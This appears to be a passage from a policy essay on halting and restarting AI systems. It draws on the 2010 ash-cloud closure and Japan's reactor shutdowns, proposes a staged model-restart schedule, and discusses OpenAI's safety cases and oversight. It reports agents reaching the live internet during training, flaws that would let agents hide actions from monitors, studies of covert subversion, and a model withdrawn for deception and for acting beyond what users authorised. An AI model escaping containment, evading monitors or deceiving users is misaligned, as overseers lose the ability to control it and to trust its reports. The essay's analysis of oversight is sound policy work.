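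The partners quickly found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, according to a progress report that Anthropic (2026) published on 22 May. Mozilla had repaired 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Repairs have been much slower in *open-source software*, which anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain. The figures in the table come from Anthropic's (2026) public count. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the count's May figures for reports and patches.

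| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Between the two dates, maintainers patched about three flaws a day while Anthropic reported 21. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the reports they already had. The true pace may be a little faster, since maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. But the count covers released patches, and nobody knows how many users have installed them.

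VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, is harsher in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger. Outsiders can't easily tell why Anthropic's own total is 629, but even that is only one in eight of the flaws reported. VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that it credits to Anthropic, and it takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But attackers would also have used few of the flaws if the inoculation had worked. Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calls the project a "fantastic PR move" and objects that outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for too much.

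Too few people are available to check and repair the flaws. Outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the candidates by November, and had confirmed 94% of those as real. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Others had asked for reports that no person had checked, and by 22 May the company had sent 1,129 of these. In October it launched a free scanning service that regularly sends unchecked reports to participating projects. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) gives the limited number of human reviewers as the reason.

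The quality of these reports is disputed. Professional testers examined 97 of the most serious findings from an early version of the service and judged that 85 were good enough to report, 11 were real but already known, and one was wrong (Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026)). But the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 reports they published, rated six as minor, and had nine still to assess. Curl may be a hard case because many people had already searched it for flaws.

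Companies can patch software they own much faster than volunteers can. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model than Mythos Preview. They were quick largely because the code was their own and they didn't have to wait for a volunteer to fix it. A government that halted AI systems to protect other software could expect large companies to make real progress in a few weeks, provided it exempted the models that write the patches. It could not expect volunteers to work as fast, so it would have to pay for more maintainers or disconnect the most exposed machines until their patches were ready.

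## Ending a halt

Officials usually plan to end a halt once it has worked. The danger may pass, as it did in Britain, where officials relaxed the livestock ban as foot-and-mouth died out. The units may pass inspection, as the licensed banks did in 1933, or engineers may fix them, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. But a halt can also end because officials change the standard units must meet, or because people stop supporting the halt, as happened in many American cities in 1918.

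Outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials changed a standard because they learned something or because they gave in to pressure. Both reasons played a part when Europe reopened its airspace in April 2010.

### The ash cloud of 2010

On 14 April 2010 the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull began throwing fine ash high into the air, and the wind carried it towards Europe. Volcanic ash melts inside a hot jet engine and hardens into glass on the parts further back. This stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over Indonesia in 1982 and of a KLM 747 over Alaska in 1989. Both crews restarted their engines and landed. International guidance therefore told pilots to avoid ash altogether, however thin. Nobody had settled how much ash an engine could tolerate, because pilots could usually fly round the cloud.

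Aircraft couldn't fly round the 2010 volcanic ash cloud, which covered some of the busiest airspace in the world. Britain closed its airspace on 15 April, and most of northern Europe did the same. Over about a week, airlines cancelled some 100,000 flights, disrupting the journeys of about ten million people. The airlines' trade association estimated that they lost $1.7 billion in revenue, with losses of up to $400 million a day at the worst point.

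By the weekend, airlines were pressing governments to reopen the airspace. KLM, Lufthansa and British Airways flew aircraft through it without passengers and reported no damage. These flights were limited evidence of safety, because ash can damage engines without the crew noticing. In 2000 a NASA research aircraft flew through thin ash from another Icelandic volcano. The crew noticed nothing wrong, but mechanics later found damage to all four engines that cost $3.2 million to repair. Finnish fighter jets that flew on 15 April 2010 came back with melted ash in their engines.

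On 19 April European transport ministers agreed to divide the airspace into zones by ash concentration. The next day Britain's Civil Aviation Authority set a limit of 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre of air. Aircraft could fly where the concentration was below that limit, with extra inspections if they flew through the more contaminated parts. British airspace reopened that night. In May the authority allowed short flights in concentrations of up to 4 milligrams per cubic metre if the engine's manufacturer agreed.

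The volcano was still erupting, and nobody had run a new programme of engine tests in five days. The limit rested mainly on the judgement of engine makers, who had been unwilling to name a safe concentration until the closure was costing their customers large sums. Pilots also had no instruments to measure the ash, so everyone relied on computer forecasts. If the true concentration was three times a forecast of 1 milligram, an aircraft that seemed well within the limit would be above it.

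Still, the limit was probably better than the old rule. No airliner is known to have lost an engine to the ash after the reopening. When another Icelandic volcano, Grímsvötn, erupted more powerfully in May 2011, airlines cancelled only about 900 of 90,000 flights, although that was partly because its ash was coarser and fell sooner. A later study by Danish and Icelandic scientists found that the ash from the first days of the 2010 eruption was hard and sharp enough to endanger aircraft, so the closure was reasonable. But regulators and engine makers should have worked out a limit in the twenty years after the KLM incident, instead of during the closure.

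### Japan's reactors

All of Japan's nuclear reactors had stopped by May 2012, although the government never ordered them all to stop. Japan had 54 reactors, which produced more than a quarter of its electricity, when an earthquake and tsunami struck on 11 March 2011 and three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi melted down. Eleven reactors shut down automatically during the earthquake. In May 2011 Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked a utility to close the Hamaoka plant, which stands in an area where seismologists expected a large earthquake. The company complied, although he had no legal power to insist.

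The rest stopped one by one for routine inspections, which the law required about every 13 months. Utilities normally restarted a reactor within months of an inspection, but now the government also wanted a test of how each reactor would withstand a disaster, and governors refused to consent to restarts. The law didn't require their consent, but utilities had long promised to ask for it. The last reactor stopped on 5 May 2012. Two reactors at the Ohi plant ran again from July 2012 until September 2013 because the government feared power cuts in the Osaka region. Japan then had no nuclear power for almost two years.

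The halt was originally meant to establish whether other plants were vulnerable in the same way as Fukushima Daiichi. While the reactors were idle, Japan replaced both its nuclear regulator and its safety rules. The old regulator had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which took over in September 2012, was independent of that ministry. Its rules, which came into force in July 2013, required utilities to plan for larger earthquakes and tsunamis, install more backup power and build emergency control rooms that could survive a terrorist attack. Old reactors had to meet them too.

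Sendai 1, in the south-west, was the first to restart under these rules, in August 2015. The authority had approved the design changes in September 2014, and the governor had consented that November. Other reactors took much longer. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant by capacity, got the authority's approval for two reactors in 2017. The authority then banned the plant from operating because of poor security, and the ban lasted more than two years. The governor didn't consent until November 2025, and the first of the two reactors restarted in January 2026.

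Judges could also stop a reactor. In March 2016 a court in Otsu ordered the Takahama plant, in a neighbouring prefecture, to shut down a reactor that had restarted only weeks earlier. A higher court overturned the order a year later. In December 2017 another court kept the Ikata 3 reactor shut until September 2018 because of a volcano about 130 kilometres away.

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa's reactor was the fifteenth to restart, and no other is known to have restarted as of early December 2026. Fewer than fifteen run on most days because some are off for inspection. Utilities have decided to scrap 21 of the original 54 reactors, and the remaining 18 have been idle for more than a decade.

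The halt lasted so long partly because a restart needed the agreement of the regulator, the governor and sometimes a judge. If each of three parties had an 80% chance of agreeing in a given year, independently of the others, all three would agree in only about half of years. Another reason was that Japan's utilities kept the power on by burning more imported gas, coal and oil, so few people felt that the reactors had to restart at once.

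### What dearer electricity did

Relying on imported fuel caused deaths, according to the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi. The fuel was expensive, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. The economists compared regions to estimate how much people cut their electricity use in response, and how many more died in very cold weather as a result. They estimated that higher prices caused about 1,280 deaths from 2011 to 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, which held 28% of the population. If the death rate from higher prices was the same in the rest of the country, the total was about 4,500.

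The paper compared this with roughly 1,230 deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima Daiichi and a projected 130 from radiation. It concluded that stopping the reactors had killed more people than the accident.

The study has several weaknesses:

- Prices also rose for other reasons. Oil was expensive during these years, and the yen lost much of its value from late 2012, which made all imported fuel dearer. Regional comparisons remove only part of this effect.
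- The government was urging people to save electricity at the same time. The economists Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that these campaigns increased deaths on very hot days because people used less air conditioning. It is difficult to separate the effects of price and persuasion.
- Fukushima prefecture's own count of deaths related to the disaster later passed 2,300, which is more than the estimate for the 21 cities, although still fewer than the national figure.
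- The accident had already happened, so its death toll is the wrong comparison. The halt could only prevent *future* accidents, and the study doesn't estimate how many it prevented.

The last objection doesn't justify the halt, because if the halt prevented no accident, nothing offset the deaths from cold. The study is good evidence that even an orderly halt with a working fallback can kill people whose deaths nobody connects with it, and that the number of deaths grows with every winter it lasts.

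### When to stop waiting

A small change turns the rule for starting a halt into a rule for ending one. Officials should continue the halt for another day only while

*r* × *s* × *L* > *c* + *h*

Here *r* is the probability that the harm would happen that day if the system were running. As before, *s* is the share of harm the halt prevents and *L* is the size of the loss. The term *c* is the daily cost, and *h* is the harm the halt itself does each day. What the halt has already cost is irrelevant to whether it should end.

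In the earlier example, *s* × *L* was $200 billion. The halt cost $2 billion a day and did $6 billion of harm over a week, or about $0.9 billion a day, so the right-hand side is about $2.9 billion. The halt is worth continuing while the chance of an attack is above 1.4% a day. If hospitals' temporary staff start to leave and *h* rises to $3 billion a day, the threshold rises to 2.5%.

*r* eventually falls below the threshold if the danger fades by itself. But if the danger is a fault in a model's weights, *r* stays the same until somebody repairs the fault, and without a repair the halt would never end under the rule. Officials therefore need to know from the start what could lower *r* and who is working on it.

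### Five choices in designing a restart

If officials set the conditions for ending a halt before it begins, they aren't under pressure from people who are losing money, but they may prepare for the wrong danger. During a halt they know the danger, but any relaxation looks like giving in. A reasonable compromise is to decide in advance who will judge whether the halt can end and how, write the technical test into the halt order, and publish the reasons for any later change.

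A government can publish a threshold while keeping its assessment methods secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that American export rules have done this for decades, with thresholds such as the length of an encryption key, so a company could at least tell whether a rule applied to it. Anthropic had no such threshold to aim for during the June 2026 shutdown of its models, which lasted nineteen days by De Mooy's count.

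In 2010 airlines asked regulators to prove that the volcanic ash was dangerous, while Japan's utilities had to prove that their reactors were safe after the Fukushima accident. The burden of proof matters most when the evidence about a unit is unclear. Suppose inspectors examine 100 units and find 60 clearly safe and 5 clearly dangerous, but can't decide about the other 35, of which 30 are in fact safe and 5 dangerous. If owners have to prove safety, the 30 safe units stay off. If the authority has to prove danger, the 5 dangerous units restart. Putting the burden on owners is better here if restarting a dangerous unit does more than six times as much harm as the loss from keeping a safe one off.

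The burden of proof can differ between a single unit and the whole system. The rules can require an owner to show that its own model is safe, while the government has to show every two weeks that the general halt is still necessary.

Unlike an open-ended order, a halt order with an expiry date ends unless officials extend it. The date forces them to look at the evidence again, but it does little to stop them from prolonging a halt if they want to. In March 2011, for example, Germany suspended its seven oldest reactors for three months. None of them restarted, because parliament voted that summer to abandon nuclear power.

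*Which units go first.* The safest units to restart are often not the most needed ones. A hospital's AI agents may be urgently needed but have access to thousands of patient records, while a chatbot that writes advertisements is harmless but can wait. It makes sense to start with needed units that can run with fewer permissions than usual. The US government did something similar in June 2026 when it let operators of critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 first.

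Each stage must also last long enough to reveal a fault. If a fault causes one incident per 10,000 unit-days (a unit-day is one unit in use for one day), the first stage needs about 30,000 unit-days for a 95% chance of at least one incident. That would take a month with 1,000 units or three days with 10,000, but the larger number would put ten times as many people at risk on the first day.

*How to stop again.* A restart is less risky and easier to approve if officials have the power to reverse it quickly. Japan's regulator used this power in March 2020, when Sendai 1 shut down because its owner had missed the deadline for the anti-terrorism facility. The reactor restarted that November.

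Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes Control Room, a tool OpenAI has built to stop models from answering jobs in its research division. Every job has an identification number, and each time it needs an answer from a model, the computers running the model check whether that number is still authorised. If a monitor has cancelled the number, the model stops answering the job within 35 seconds. The delay arises because the computers store recent permissions instead of requesting them every time. If Control Room breaks, no job gets an answer. Control Room controls only the model, so a program that an agent has already started elsewhere would presumably keep running. It also covers only research, since OpenAI has separate ways to take down the models its customers use.

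### A model restart schedule

Suppose AI agents have attacked a country's payment systems and the government has halted all frontier models. The schedule below would return the models to service in five stages. Its numbers are only illustrations, but each is measurable.

| Stage | What may run | What somebody must show first | Shortest stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests on isolated computers | Inspectors find at least 99% of registered chips idle | 3 days |
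| 2 | Essential services without internet access, up to 1% of normal use | Investigators know the cause, and the safeguards stop all of 300 replayed attacks | 7 days |
| 3 | Chatbots without tools, up to 25% of normal use | Stage 2 produced no unauthorised action, and a surprise drill stopped every service within five minutes | 7 days |
| 4 | All chatbots, and agents whose actions a person approves | Stage 3 produced no unauthorised action, and companies have replaced every password the attackers could have stolen | 14 days |
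| 5 | Everything | Agents have worked for 30,000 agent-days without an unauthorised action, and outside inspectors have published their findings | No limit |

If the safeguards stop all 300 test attacks, inspectors can be about 95% sure that the safeguards would miss fewer than 1% of attacks of the same kind. The inspectors would learn little about other kinds of attack, so some of the 300 should come from people who weren't involved in the repair.

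A model that takes even one unauthorised action goes back to stage 1. If a second developer's model does something similar within a week, every model goes back one stage, because they probably share the cause. Otherwise, each developer can advance through the stages at its own pace. This gives developers a reason to hurry, so outside inspectors should approve each advance.

The whole schedule takes at least 31 days, so a halt order that expires after 14 days would need two renewals. At each renewal, officials would have to say which stage the system had reached and what was preventing the next one.

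### OpenAI's safety cases

To pass such gates, a developer needs to explain why its evidence is good enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries in which a failure can kill people have long used safety cases. By the time Grímsvötn erupted, for example, British airlines needed the regulator to accept a safety case before they could fly through denser ash.

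A safety case breaks one large claim into smaller, testable ones. Apollo Research, one of the outside assessors working at OpenAI, is examining four claims about whether models might secretly work against the company. According to thezvi, the claims are that training didn't reward such subversion, demanding tests don't bring it out, models haven't attempted it in use inside the company, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim depends on the fourth, because if monitors can't detect the reasoning, attempts may have gone unnoticed.

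On 28 September 2026, eight days after one of its agents got online during training, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers across the industry should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls these an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

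The guidelines cover how well the model is aligned, how the company contains and monitors it, and how investigators should deal with incidents. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site ITHome (IT之家), summarises the main rules on who decides. Several senior managers review each safety case, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. The managers in charge of training would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If a model turns out to be misaligned, the company should be able to trace everything it was used for, such as writing training data or grading another model, and undo the effects, which a restart can easily hide.

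OpenAI restarted work in stages after the attack on Hugging Face. It assessed research jobs individually before they could resume, and held back its largest planned training run while it carried out smaller ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Its expanded monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. A company falling behind a competitor will be tempted to cut such monitoring to save computing power.

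In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a permanent system that divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by employees and release to the public. It requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, when OpenAI knows least about a model's alignment, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Employees then let the model use more tools and connections, so the company has to rely more on the model's behaviour. This order is sensible because the model gets more access only as evidence about it accumulates.

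### When the halted company is the judge

OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the standard. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. In the vaguer November account, decisions about whether the protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the safety group, wording that doesn't require anyone to consult the group.

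In tests before OpenAI's restart on 1 October, its own agents reached the live internet. The company nevertheless said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. This claim doesn't exclude a route that is difficult to exploit. The Straits Times reports that one of the flaws METR and Redwood Research had found earlier would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. Neither organisation had verified OpenAI's repairs. The company may well have been right to restart after 11 days, but outsiders can't tell because OpenAI designed the test, ran it and judged the results itself.

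Giving each of several managers a veto helps less than it seems to. Suppose that each of three managers would spot 70% of unsafe runs. If they judge independently, only 2.7% of unsafe runs get past all three. But if all three rely on the same report from the training team and so miss the same problems, the second and third vetoes add nothing, and 30% get past. The managers also have the same employer and competitors. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would like the board and ordinary technical staff to have vetoes too, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management. He also wants a failed or abandoned attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident, and doubts that even the full list of guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

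In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its best model, because tests showed more deception and a tendency to go beyond what users had authorised. This is evidence that the company's reviews have some force. But the decision was a fairly easy one, since customers don't want a model that misleads them about what it has done, and Altman himself described it as part of the normal course of business. It would be stronger evidence if OpenAI held back a model that customers wanted and that was dangerous only to other people.

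OpenAI doesn't defend this arrangement as permanent. Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing these risks. He calls for mandatory national requirements, independent checks and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants an outside check sooner, and in September he asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved its safeguards.

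Japan's experience supports moving the decision outside the company, but also shows that doing so may cause long delays. The new regulator was independent enough to reject a reactor outright, as it did with Tsuruga 2 in November 2024 because of a possible active fault underneath, but the decision came nine years after the owner applied. An AI regulator could avoid some of that delay if the developer had to write the safety case and the regulator had to accept or reject it, with reasons, by a fixed date. If the regulator missed the date, the model should stay off and the decision should pass to a court. If the model restarted automatically instead, a developer could benefit from submitting a case too complicated to read in time.

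### Halts that never end and halts that collapse

Matthew Barnett, a researcher in the 2023 debate on pausing AI, worried that a pause might never end. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years through restrictions with no fixed expiry date. Governments might write an indefinite ban into law, extend a temporary one as Germany did, or set safety requirements that nobody could meet.

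Barnett expected governments to extend a temporary pause by default. If AI systems might hide their intentions even under close examination, no developer can prove that a new one is safe, so a rule that demands proof won't be satisfied in six months, or perhaps in decades. The overhang also grows every year, which gives officials another reason to wait. He thought a pause that long would eventually require a world government with intrusive surveillance powers, because the cost of training a given model keeps falling, and that people would meanwhile go without AI's benefits.

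His argument is about pausing development. A halt on use is less likely to continue by default, because millions of people notice at once what they have lost. But it still can if the fallback is tolerable, as it was in Japan, or if the restart conditions multiply. Some campaigners say society should stop AI first and decide how to restart it later, just as people put out a fire before they discuss whether to go on living in the house. That is fair for the first few days of an emergency. Some of them also want to use the time for wider reforms, such as new rights over personal data or a better way for society to make decisions. Those may be good ideas, but they can't serve as restart conditions, because no inspector could certify that society now makes better decisions.

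A halt could also collapse before anyone is ready for it to end. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasters at AI Futures Project, recommends a "Plan A" in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The forecasters also considered a stricter alternative, Plan S, which would shut down frontier AI almost completely. Progress would slow at least tenfold, and research into better training methods would become as taboo as human cloning. They think Plan S is simpler and harder to get wrong, but that the agreement might well collapse within a decade. Even a 7% chance of collapse each year would make it slightly less likely than not to last ten years. The AI race would then resume, possibly after a war or with a large stock of unused computing power.

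The two worries can come true together if a halt becomes indefinite for everyone who obeys it but has already collapsed for one group that doesn't. One of the scenario's authors imagines Plan S in 2040, when people have got used to life without the technology and governments are still arguing about how to restart it safely and share the power it brings, in talks that seem likely never to end. Meanwhile, a secret project has kept improving its methods and is a few years from automating AI research.

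Barnett's own list of pauses that became permanent includes a case of this kind. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. The halt had no inspectors and no agreed end. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. A treaty banned tests in the atmosphere in 1963, after both sides had exploded far more bombs than in a normal year. The ban lasted, partly because each country could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance. The treaty didn't cover underground tests, which were much harder to detect and continued for decades.
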